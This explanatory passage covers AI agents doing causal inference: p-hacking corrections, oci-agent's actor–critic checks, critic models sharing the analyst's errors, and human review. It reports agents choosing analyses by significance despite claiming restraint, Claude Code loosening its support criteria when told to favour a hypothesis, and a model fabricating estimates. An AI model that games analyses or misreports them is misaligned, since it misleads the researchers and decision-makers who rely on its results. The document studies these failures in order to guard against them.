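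The most serious gap for causal inference is shared bias, because an m-value shows only how unusual a result is among the sampled specifications. Suppose 98% of the specifications for the larger hospital leave out severity and give estimates near +13 points, while the other 2% include it and give the true effect of −5. The correct result then has an m-value of 0.04 and looks suspicious because most specifications share the same error. If the hospital never recorded severity, every specification is wrong and the agents agree closely.

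### Correcting the p-value by rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues instead use reruns to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result, a method called selective replay. They run the agent's finished code on random subsamples of the original data and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at least as small as the reported one. A fresh agent with the original prompt then analyses each subsample, and they record how often it chooses the same analysis.

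Let u be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of agents that choose the same analysis on favourable subsamples, and a₀ the share that do so on the others. The corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀]

If the agent reported p = 0.03 and chose the same analysis 60% of the time on favourable subsamples but 25% on the others, the corrected p-value would be 0.018/(0.018 + 0.2425) = 0.069, which is no longer significant. If it chose the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the p-value would stay at 0.03. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to near 5%.

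Unlike the m-value, this doesn't require a reference sample of the analyses an analyst might have run. It also doesn't rely on the agent's reports of limiting its search. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

Selective replay works only under strict conditions. When rerun, the agent must choose the same analysis fairly often, which is unlikely after a vague request for something interesting. The user must not have changed the prompt after seeing results, because replay can rerun the agent but not the user. The p-value must also be one that would have been valid if the analyst had chosen the analysis in advance. If severity is missing, the p-value wouldn't meet that condition, and selective replay would correct for the search but not for the confounding.

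### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A team can also limit the search before it starts. When He and colleagues made the models fix each analysis before the next batch of outcomes arrived, the rate of false findings fell from 9.6–12.5% to 5.4–7.9%. When the researchers reran the same analyses on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose back to 8.8–12.1%, so the protection came from fixing each analysis in advance, not from better analyses.

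A decision rule must also define what will count as support. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, some of Claude Code's plans required a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Without such a rule, an agent can run a sound set of regressions and decide what counts as support after seeing the results.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's switch to 90% support mainly to missing rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans had an explicit rule, and only eight of 20 did when it was told to favour the hypothesis. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because results also changed among the runs with a rule. Under neutral instructions, none of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. When the agent was told to favour it, at least six of the eight did, since 18 of the 20 runs supported it and only 12 had no rule. The agent wrote those eight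 rules after receiving the instruction, and in three runs it loosened or stretched the criterion. Someone without a stake in the result should write or at least approve the rule before the agent starts.

A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. Under the same instruction, five of Codex's 20 runs accepted the hypothesis if either the stock or the flow of immigrants had a significant negative effect, while one did so under neutral instructions. If the two tests were independent, accepting either result would nearly double the chance of false support.

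Preregistration, which means storing a dated plan before the analysis, is harder to verify with hospital records than in a new experiment because the data already exist. A team could give the agent the treatments and covariates but withhold the outcomes until the agent has stored its plan. The plan can still contain a bad adjustment set, which the agent will then use.

### Complete logs

Unlike a person, an agent can record every specification it fits with almost no extra effort. Readers can then detect selection by comparing the reported result with the others in the log. Bias in exploration is harder to see, because the specifications in a run may, as a whole, favor one conclusion. A reader with only the pro-immigration agent's 100 specifications would see plenty of variation but not know that an agent with other instructions would have used immigrant stocks more often.

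Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data, which would help. But researchers can still choose which prompts and logs to publish. Someone who runs 20 agents can publish the complete log of one and delete the other 19. A project's record is complete only if the organisation automatically logs every session, stores the logs where the analyst can't edit them, and links each one to the project. Even a complete record won't include an analysis that no agent proposed, such as one that adjusts for frailty.

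### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

When a language model produces the data, a researcher can try different prompts on existing models until one gives the desired labels. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing in advance to the prompt, the settings, the statistical test and a list of eligible future models. The researcher then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released, so nobody could have tuned the prompt to it. In their study, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

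Thomas and colleagues tested 11 prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks in which the claimed effect was absent. In one, the models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. A setting that produced a false effect with one model failed to do so with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a test that the researchers had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared.

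The protocol does stop researchers from publishing a lucky result, but the diary test gives little evidence that it also stops prompts that reliably push models in one direction. The models judged 100 pairs of days, and a result counted as a false effect if at least 53% of the judgments went in the desired direction. Random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and would then miss it on the next attempt 69% of the time. The observed failure rate of 73% is close to that.

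Preregistering a plan and waiting for a new model to run it offers less protection when an agent chooses specifications than when it labels texts. If the plan fixes the code, the new model will run that code on the same hospital records and get the same estimate, so any chance pattern that made the specification attractive will still affect the result. Waiting helps if the model supplies some of the data, for instance by reading severity from clinical notes. A team could instead preregister only the question and the prompt and let the new model choose the specification. This would prevent the team from trying prompts until one gave the result it wanted, but the agent could still try many specifications during its run. And if the new model learned from the same published studies as the old one, it may well leave out the same confounder.

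## Automatic checks on the agent's analysis

Specifying an analysis in advance stops an agent from searching for a convenient result, but it doesn't show that the analysis is sound. Software diagnostics can test part of its soundness, and an agent can run many of them on every analysis with very little effort. Netflix designed oci-agent around such diagnostics.

### How oci-agent checks its own work

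Chou and colleagues divide the work among three roles. A person, the principal, writes the plan, which names the treatment, the outcome and the potential confounders. A software agent, the actor, turns the plan into settings for a prepared notebook and runs the notebook, which calculates doubly robust (AIPW) estimates with code from open libraries. A second agent, the critic, reads the output, grades it and suggests changes for another round. The possible grades are not satisfactory, satisfactory with caveats and fully satisfactory, according to InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026). The agents save every plan, setting and notebook, so the principal can rerun the analysis.

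The critic relies on two main diagnostics. Covariate balance measures how similar the treated and untreated groups are, using the standardised mean difference for each covariate:

SMD = (mean among treated − mean among untreated) / √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2]

Here s₁ and s₀ are the covariate's standard deviations in the two groups. The SMD should be between −0.2 and 0.2, after weighting if necessary. In the larger hospital, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients were severe cases. Each group's standard deviation is 0.4, so the SMD is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, far above the limit. If the analyst weights patients by the inverse of their probability of being in the group they were in, each group becomes half severe and half mild, and the SMD falls to zero.

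The overlap diagnostic checks whether the estimated propensity scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A treated patient with a score of 0.01 would get a weight of 100, so a few such patients could largely determine the estimate.

### How trimming changes the estimand

When overlap is poor, oci-agent trims the data, which means it drops everyone whose propensity score is outside the limits. This makes the estimate more stable, but it also changes whose treatment effect the estimate describes. Suppose another hospital has these 1,000 patients:

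| Patients | Number | Share who got the drug | Effect on mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 95% | −12 points |
| Moderate | 300 | 50% | −6 points |
| Mild | 500 | 5% | −1 point |

The average effect is −4.7 points for all patients and −8.8 for those who got the drug. Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 leaves only the moderate cases, so the analysis returns −6 points. That estimate is correct for moderate cases, but a hospital that used it to decide whether to give everyone the drug would overestimate the benefit.

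After trimming, Chou and colleagues call the estimate the average treatment effect on the overlap (ATO), and they require the critic to say that this, not the ATE, is the trustworthy estimand. That caveat is easily lost when someone copies the number into a slide. It can also be hard to act on, because with dozens of covariates the remaining patients are those with middling propensity scores, whom a doctor could not recognise at the bedside.

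### The estimate that shrank by three quarters

Netflix wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment made members more likely to still be subscribed two months later. Chou and colleagues first gave the analysis plan to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no other guidance. The model ran a linear regression with the listed controls and wrote a polished report. When the same model worked inside oci-agent, its estimate was 25% as large as the first.

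The critic had detected that most members had a tiny estimated probability of trying the new offering. The early adopters who did try it may be heavy Netflix users who are likely to stay anyway. After trimming, the estimate hardly changed with the agent's choice of limits, even when they were as loose as 0.005 and 0.995.

The smaller estimate is more believable, but nobody knows the true effect. The two estimates may also describe different groups of members, in which case some of the gap isn't an error. InfoQ reports that the critic also flagged a failed placebo test, meaning the analysis found an effect where none should exist. Unless a later round fixed the problem, this failure counts against the smaller estimate too.

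### Tests of oci-agent with known answers

Chou and colleagues tested oci-agent on 231 simulated datasets from a 2016 competition, for which the true effects are known. For the effect on treated units, its 95% intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time, and its errors were small compared with those of the 44 competing methods. To test the critic, they switched to the ATE, which is harder to estimate in these datasets because overlap is often poor.

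The critic passed 192 of the 231 ATE estimates and failed 39. The passed estimates had a significantly lower average error and more trustworthy intervals, but Chou and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a chart. Someone relying on a single passed estimate would also need to know how many of the 192 were badly wrong, which an average doesn't show.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same plan with five levels of support (scaffolding) on ten of the datasets:

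1. The plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file.
2. The plan with the full dataset pasted into the prompt.
3. The ability to write and run Python code.
4. The same, with an instruction to use double machine learning, a method that adjusts for covariates with flexible models.
5. The full oci-agent workflow.

At the lowest level, the model made up estimates that had no correlation with the truth. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effect in nine of ten datasets and had the smallest errors and best intervals of the five levels. The full workflow is best compared with the fourth level, since few analysts would ask for an estimate from a model that can't run code. Ten datasets and one model are also too few to generalise from with much confidence, and stronger models may need less support.

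The job-training experiment provided a test on real data, but a model might reproduce its well-known answer of $1,794 from memory. Chou and colleagues therefore disguised the data by resampling the rows, renaming the columns and adding a known amount to the treated group's earnings. A memorised estimate would not change with the amount added. When Sonnet 4.6 had the full data in its prompt, its estimate changed by about 80 cents for every dollar added, so the model was mostly analysing the data.

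On the disguised data, oci-agent's median error was 52% with one comparison survey (PSID) and 19% with the other (CPS). For an effect of $1,794, those errors would be about $930 and $340. This is a big improvement on the plain differences in means, which are off by 948% and 574%. When the model wrote its own code, the error was not reliably below 100%. The critic refused to certify the PSID analysis in all but one repetition because overlap was so poor. That was the right decision, since the PSID estimate is typically off by half.

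The evidence on subgroups is weaker. On simulated data about a school programme, oci-agent's intervals contained the true effect for all 14 levels of a student characteristic, but Claude Sonnet 5 without any workflow had a smaller average error (0.059 against 0.103). The true differences were close to zero, so a model that estimated differences near zero did well. Chou and colleagues reasonably call this benchmark unrealistic. They then built a simulation with larger differences, and oci-agent performed best. That result deserves less weight because they designed the test after seeing the unfavourable one.

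For treatments that vary in amount, such as hours of viewing, Chou and colleagues made 20 estimates from 11 of their own datasets. The full workflow again had the smallest errors and best intervals. In a related Netflix case, treatment B seemed to improve retention until the model also included treatment A, after which B's effect was close to insignificant. They conclude that part of B's apparent effect reflects its correlation with A. But the diagnostics can't determine whether B works partly by encouraging members to do A, in which case A is a mediator and the joint model hides a real benefit.

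All these results come from the tool's own developers. More importantly, the organisers built the competition datasets to satisfy unconfoundedness, so no confounder was missing. The critic's success there shows that it can recognise poor overlap, but these datasets can't show whether it can recognise a missing confounder.

### When the diagnostics look perfect and the estimate is wrong

Suppose the larger hospital recorded its patients' age and sex but not their severity, and doctors ignored age and sex when prescribing the drug. The treated and untreated groups would have the same average age and share of women, so every SMD would be about zero. The propensity model would give every patient a score of about 0.5, in the middle of the permitted range. The analysis would pass both checks, but it would estimate an effect of +13 points when the true effect is −5.

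Adding severity to the data would worsen the diagnostics, with an SMD of 1.5 before weighting and propensity scores of 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that revises its analysis until the diagnostics pass could therefore wrongly drop the covariate that worsens them. In the Netflix case, leaving out members' earlier viewing could have improved overlap but brought back the early-adopter bias. The oci-agent is instructed to trim the data instead. A looser system that keeps switching methods until one passes, as Causal AI Scientist does, would need an explicit rule against dropping confounders.

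Mediators and colliders can also pass a balance check. If an agent adjusts for bacterial load on day three, weighting makes the groups similar on that variable too, which makes the balance table look better.

### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

Data can't rule out a missing confounder, but an analyst can calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit that holds for any confounder or set of confounders. It depends on two numbers, which *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) defines as follows for a treatment that seems to raise risk:

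- a is the largest ratio between how common any value of the confounder is among the treated and among the untreated.
- b is the largest ratio between the risks of the outcome at two values of the confounder, within either treatment group.

Confounding can then inflate the risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, by at most

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

Without severity, the pneumonia drug has a risk ratio of 29%/16% = 1.81. The E-value is the strength that a and b would both need, if they were equal, for confounding to explain all of this. Setting a = b = E and B = RR gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and so

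E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)] = 1.81 + √(1.81 × 0.81) ≈ 3.0

Severity exceeds this on both counts. Severe cases are four times as common among the treated (80% against 20%), so a = 4. Among patients on the drug, severe cases die seven times as often as mild ones (35% against 5%), so b = 7. The limit is 28/10 = 2.8, so the true risk ratio could be as low as 1.81/2.8 = 0.65. The true ratio is 20%/25% = 0.80, so accounting for severity turns the apparent harm into a benefit.

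An ordinary clinical variable was strong enough to overturn the result, although a reader might find the result's E-value of 3.0 reassuring. The E-value measures how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away the result, but deciding whether such a confounder exists takes medical knowledge. The confounder's associations with treatment and with death also needn't be equally strong. A confounder only twice as common among the treated could explain away the result if it raised the risk of death 9.7 times.

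According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), this kind of analysis works best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes alternatives, including the G-value, which is the distance from no effect to the nearer end of the 95% interval. For the estimate of 13 ± 3.6 points, the G-value is 9.4 points, about half the bias caused by leaving out severity.

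*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* asked four language models to reproduce 11 E-values from four published studies, without giving them the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 11 right. DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23, and ten of its answers were too high, which makes a finding look more robust to unmeasured confounding than it is. The three accurate models also avoided an error in the paper, whose formula gives an E-value of 1.20 for a risk ratio of 0.80. The correct value is 1.81, because the analyst must first invert any ratio below 1.

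The models' interpretations were less consistent. For the link between smoking and lung fibrosis, with an E-value of 3.7, ChatGPT and Claude called it unlikely that confounding explained the result, while Gemini called it possible. DeepSeek answered "possibly" in all 11 cases. The other models' verdicts followed the size of the E-value. The paper treats this as a strength, but a model that judged mainly by size might also accept the pneumonia result.

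The models mostly suggested sensible missing confounders, such as workplace dust exposure in the smoking study. But for a study of Alzheimer's drugs, Gemini suggested how consistently patients took the drugs as a confounder. This is determined after treatment starts, so an agent that adjusted for it could introduce bias.

### Negative controls and placebo outcomes

A negative control is a test for an effect that can't exist. The most common kind uses a placebo outcome, which the treatment can't affect but the suspected confounders can. Suppose the larger hospital has records of which patients needed oxygen in the ambulance, before they could have received the drug. Half of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones needed it. Among those who later got the drug, 42% had needed oxygen (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 18% of the others.

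An agent that leaves out severity would find that the drug raises patients' need for oxygen by 24 points before they have taken it. Only confounding or a data error could produce that result. If the agent adjusts for severity, the difference disappears. Unlike checks of balance and overlap, this check can reveal a confounder that nobody recorded, because the confounder also affects a variable that was recorded.

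The check works only if the missing confounder affects the placebo outcome. Old bone fractures would be a poor choice here because the severity of pneumonia doesn't affect them, so the analysis would pass while still being 18 points off. An agent could also try several placebo outcomes and report one that passes, so the plan should name them in advance. Analysts can also keep the real outcome and substitute a negative control treatment, such as a vitamin that doctors give to the same patients but that can't affect mortality.

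A similar-sounding test is much weaker. The agent shuffles the treatment column at random and checks that the estimated effect falls to about zero. This catches some coding errors, but shuffling also breaks the link between severity and treatment, so the test passes even when the analysis leaves out severity. An agent could truthfully report that its analysis "passed a placebo test" when it had tested only the code.

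### Planting a known effect

A planted-effect test runs the agent's code on simulated data with a known effect. If the team keeps the hospital's real covariates and treatments and simulates only the deaths, the test also reveals poor overlap through large errors.

The planted effect should differ between patients. If the drug lowers everyone's mortality by 5 points in the simulation, the ATE, the effect on the treated and the effect after trimming are all −5, so code that estimates the wrong one still passes. With the effects of −12, −6 and −1 from the trimming example, the ATE is −4.7, and code that returns a different effect fails.

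A team can also add a known amount to real outcomes, as Chou and colleagues did with the job-training data, and check whether the estimate moves by the same amount. Suppose severity is missing and the team adds three points to mortality among the treated. The estimate should rise from 13 to 16 points. If it does, the code passes the check, but both estimates are still 18 points too high.

Automatic scoring also introduces errors. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to find the treatment effect in each program's output and compared the model's pass-or-fail decisions with a person's. The decisions matched in 39 of 44 cases. Where possible, the agent's code should save its estimate in a fixed place, so that no model has to interpret the output.

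### Comparing the estimate with a trial

Agreement with a randomised trial is the most demanding check. If a trial found that the pneumonia drug lowered mortality by 5 points, an estimate that it raised mortality by 13 points would be hard to defend, whatever the diagnostics showed.

Comparing the agent's estimate with the trial's can miss smaller biases. The agent's estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the trial's is 2 points, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 2.7 points and would be statistically significant only if it exceeded 5.3 points. The comparison would usually miss an unrecorded confounder that shifts the agent's estimate by 3 points. The two results can also differ when both are right, because the trial may have excluded the oldest or sickest patients.

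The agent shouldn't have access to the trial's result while it works, or it may keep revising the analysis until its estimate matches. If the trial is famous, the result may also be in the model's training data, so hiding the file isn't enough. This is why Chou and colleagues put so much effort into disguising the job-training data.

### Which checks catch which errors

No single check covers every common error, and some errors escape nearly all of them.

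| Error | Balance and overlap | E-value | Placebo outcome | Planted effect | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing confounder | No | Shows the strength needed | Yes, if it affects the placebo outcome | No | Yes, if the bias is large |
| Adjusting for a collider | No | No | Sometimes | Only if the simulation includes the collider | Yes, if the bias is large |
| Wrong estimand | No | No | No | Yes, if the planted effect varies | Sometimes |
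| Coding error | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Usually | Yes, if the error is large |
| Poor overlap | Yes | No | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Selective reporting | No | No | No | Only if the whole agent is rerun | Sometimes |

Checking each analysis separately can miss selective reporting, because every analysis an agent tried may pass. To test for it, a team would have to rerun the whole agent, including its search through possible analyses, on data with no effect and count the significant findings. Complete logs and m-values also address this problem.

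The first column lists the checks that are easiest to automate, but they cover the fewest problems. An agent that reports "all diagnostics passed" has usually ruled out only poor overlap and perhaps a few coding errors.

### Whether a critic shares the analyst's errors

A critic agent can also read the plan and question the covariates, which no formula does. The worry is that it will accept a collider for the same reason the analyst chose it, especially if both run on the same model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

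p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose an analyst agent mistakes a collider for a confounder 30% of the time. The table shows how often each critic would make the same mistake and fail to flag the error.

| Critic | Critic's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Different model family | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| Same family | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
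| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 10.4% |
| Exactly the same errors | 30% | 1 | 30.0% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively. They tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, changing families reduced shared errors only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate critic would help more than one that merely comes from a different family. Judging whether a causal analysis is sound is harder than judging these claims, so the numbers may not apply to it.

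Other studies also find that models from different companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. Models used as graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

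*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Part of any such correlation comes from events that surprised everyone rather than from shared bad reasoning. But in one clear case of shared bad reasoning in causal analysis, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate of 5.075.

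Critics can still be useful. oci-agent's critic did well on the competition data even though it apparently ran on the same model as the actor, probably because fixed code calculated the diagnostics the critic judged. A critic is more likely to repeat the analyst's mistake when it can rely only on the model's own knowledge, such as when it decides whether the covariate list is complete. Giving the critic evidence the analyst didn't use, such as the date of each measurement, should help more than asking it to reconsider.

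A consistency check can expose some shared errors even when no one knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite. A team could ask both agents, in separate sessions, whether the drug can affect a certain laboratory result and whether the result is independent of the drug. An agent that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. The other shared errors were consistent, so the check could not distinguish them from correct answers.

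A team can test a critic by giving it analyses with known faults. It could take 100 sound analyses, remove a confounder from half of them, and count how many of each kind the critic rejects. The team needs both counts to work out what share of the analyses the critic passes are faulty. If one analysis in five is faulty, and the critic rejects 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, then 10% of those it passes are still faulty. The published evaluations of oci-agent don't include a test with a deliberately hidden confounder, so nobody yet knows how reliable its "fully satisfactory" grade is when a confounder is missing.

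## What human reviewers can catch and how to organise their work

A human reviewer may have information that neither an agent nor its critic has, such as how a hospital's doctors decide who gets a drug. But reviewers miss errors too, and they often disagree about what counts as one.

### Forty analyses with three reviewers each

After running agents with opposing beliefs, Miao and colleagues randomly selected 40 of the reported analyses for human review, ten for each question and half from each side of the debate. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics rated each analysis without knowing that an agent had produced it or which belief the agent's instructions had stated.

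The reviewers read the research question, a description of the data and a summary of the specification. They were to pass an analysis if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable way to answer the question, and to fail it if it contained an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. Of the 40 analyses, 31 (78%) received a pass from at least two of the three reviewers, and the average reviewer passed 69%.

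Their agreement was low, at 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

AC1 = (A − C)/(1 − C), where C = 2q(1 − q)

Here A is the share of matching verdicts and q is the average pass rate. With q = 0.69, an AC1 of 0.30 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two people who each passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²), and a majority of three such people would pass 77% of the analyses. These figures are close to the real reviewers' figures.

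The 78% is weak evidence that the opposing conclusions came from sound analyses, because the reviewers agreed so little, though Miao and colleagues take it as confirmation. None of the 40 analyses had a known fault, so the experiment can't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

### What the final specification leaves out

One of the summaries describes a regression of support for government-provided jobs on the immigrant share of the population, using data on 58,270 people in 35 countries. A reviewer can read this and ask whether countries with many immigrants differ in other ways. But the summary leaves out the 99 other specifications the agent fitted, their results and its reason for choosing this one.

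A summary also hides mistakes in the data and code. If a report on the pneumonia drug says "adjusted for severity", the reader can't tell whether doctors recorded severity before the first dose, or whether a language model extracted it from notes and got a tenth of the labels wrong.

Under their instructions, reviewers could not fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same data would share. That rule makes sense for comparing analysts, but it made a confounder missing from the data even harder to catch. If the larger hospital never recorded severity, for example, every analysis of its records would leave severity out, and a reviewer following the instructions would pass the estimate that the drug raises mortality by 13 points.

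Reviewers do better with the full record of the agent's work. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) present a research agent that stores every query, result and version of its code. A separate audit agent can search this record and answer a reviewer's questions. To test it, they falsified 25 of 50 claims from the research agent's report on classifying stars. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol identified the false claims with an F1 score of 0.97 when it had the record and 0.27 when it had only the report.

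They then gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper the agent had written on protein mutations. Four had the paper and the code, and only one of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the record and the audit agent, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were tiny, and the planted errors were all places where the paper misreported the agent's work. This kind of audit would miss a bad adjustment set that the agent reported accurately.

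### Finding errors with and without AI help

The reproduction experiment with 103 teams, described earlier, also measured how many coding errors people find. According to *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, the organisers chose studies with errors they knew about but had not disclosed, such as badly merged datasets. The teams had up to seven hours to reproduce a result, look for errors and propose two robustness checks. An error counted as major if it could affect the estimate.

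| Teams | Major errors found (average) | Minor errors found (average) | Proposed two good robustness checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.70 | 1.00 | 88% |
| ChatGPT as assistant | 0.74 | 1.40 | 86% |
| ChatGPT in the lead | 0.23 | 0.69 | 63% |

Teams without AI found significantly more major errors than teams with an assistant. But the gap is less clear than the averages suggest, because results varied widely between teams and those using the Stata software without AI did far better than everyone else. The paper's regression results imply that teams without AI missed roughly 78% of the known errors, teams with an assistant 82% and ChatGPT-led teams 93%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, and it is less worrying than how many errors even the teams without AI missed.

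People also overestimated how much the assistant helped. In later focus groups, members of the teams that used ChatGPT said it had sped up their work, but these teams had been no faster than those without it.

This experiment resembles causal analysis in its data preparation and regression code, but participants weren't asked to judge an adjustment set, and the models date from 2024. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4, in which five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent, and the agent needed no help in 19 of 25 sessions. Current agents therefore save time on reproduction. But the team had no verified answers to compare with, so the experiment can't show whether people noticed when the agent was wrong.

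On a related benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents got 93% of tasks right but reported an average confidence of only 32%. The agents' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A team that reviewed only the analyses its agent was unsure about would therefore catch few more errors than if it picked the same number at random.

AI reviewers can find many errors that people miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A missing confounder is also an omission, so it may be among the errors AI reviewers are worst at finding. Litvak didn't count false alarms.

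Human peer reviewers aren't reliable either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. But people and models tend to find different problems. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four Claude agents with graduate students who reviewed 72 data-analysis projects. The agents were better at finding coding errors and invalid statistical methods, while the students were better at interpretation and at criticism that required subject knowledge. This supports using AI to check the code and having people concentrate on what the variables mean and whether the assumptions hold.

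People also differ in how they check an analysis. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), a study of analysts from a software company, distinguishes those who start from the procedure, such as the code, from those who start from the data. The hospital would need both approaches, because a reviewer who checks only the code can miss that the query returned the wrong patients, and one who checks only the data can miss a wrong adjustment set.

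### When experts follow wrong advice

Experts may also abandon a correct judgment when an AI system contradicts it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own, then saw answers from CORA, a system that cites medical sources, and could revise their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model well behind today's best.

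Overall, CORA's advice raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in two of the 25 where they saw no such support.

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. The task still resembles the step of a causal analysis where an agent proposes a confounder, cites papers and asks an expert to agree. Citing real papers can make a wrong arrow in a causal graph look convincing, especially to a reviewer who only checks that the papers exist.

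Other experiments with experts had similar results. In one randomised study summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An agent can make checking easier by showing when doctors recorded each covariate and when treatment began. A paragraph on why a covariate "plausibly confounds the relationship" is much harder to check.

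### How six missed errors become twelve

Suppose a team reviews 100 analyses, 15 of which are wrong, and rejects none of the sound ones. If the reviewers catch 60% of the wrong analyses, they approve 91 analyses, of which six (7%) are wrong. If they catch 20%, they approve 97, of which 12 (12%) are wrong.

A heavier workload alone could move the same reviewers from the first case to the second. Suppose a careful check takes two hours and catches 60% of errors, while a quick read takes 15 minutes and catches 10%. With 60 hours a month, the team can check 30 analyses carefully. If agents raise the output to 100 analyses a month, the team can review them all with 20 careful checks and 80 quick reads. At an average of 0.15 errors per analysis, the careful checks would find 1.8 errors on average and the quick reads 1.2, three in total. Checking all 100 carefully would take 200 hours.

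The team may not notice the decline, because it sees only the errors it catches. When the number found per 100 analyses falls from nine to three, a manager could conclude that the agent has improved and cut the review time to 40 hours. The reviewers could then check only about nine analyses carefully and would find about two errors, which would look like further improvement. A team should expect to find three errors in 100 analyses if five are wrong and it catches 60%, but also if 15 are wrong and it catches 20%.

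The detection rates and times in this example are invented, but people do check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when that took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military that traces over-reliance on automated advice to how people divide their attention. Some studies reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found more reliance under time pressure, and others found less.

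*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams used Claude, ChatGPT and other tools to write an empirical paper. The teams produced material faster than they could evaluate it together, and private conversations with the models made it harder for colleagues to follow each other's work. The simplest way to keep review from falling behind is to limit the number of analyses to what the reviewers can check, which would be 30 a month for the team in the earlier example.

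### Decisions to make before anyone sees an estimate

People should settle the estimand and the untestable assumptions before they see any results. For the pneumonia drug, a doctor and a statistician would write down whose treatment effect they want to know, when follow-up starts, and why treated and untreated patients with the same covariates should be comparable. The doctor can also point out at this stage that frailty affects prescribing and isn't in the records. If the team can't defend the comparison, it can drop the study before anyone has seen a result they want to keep.

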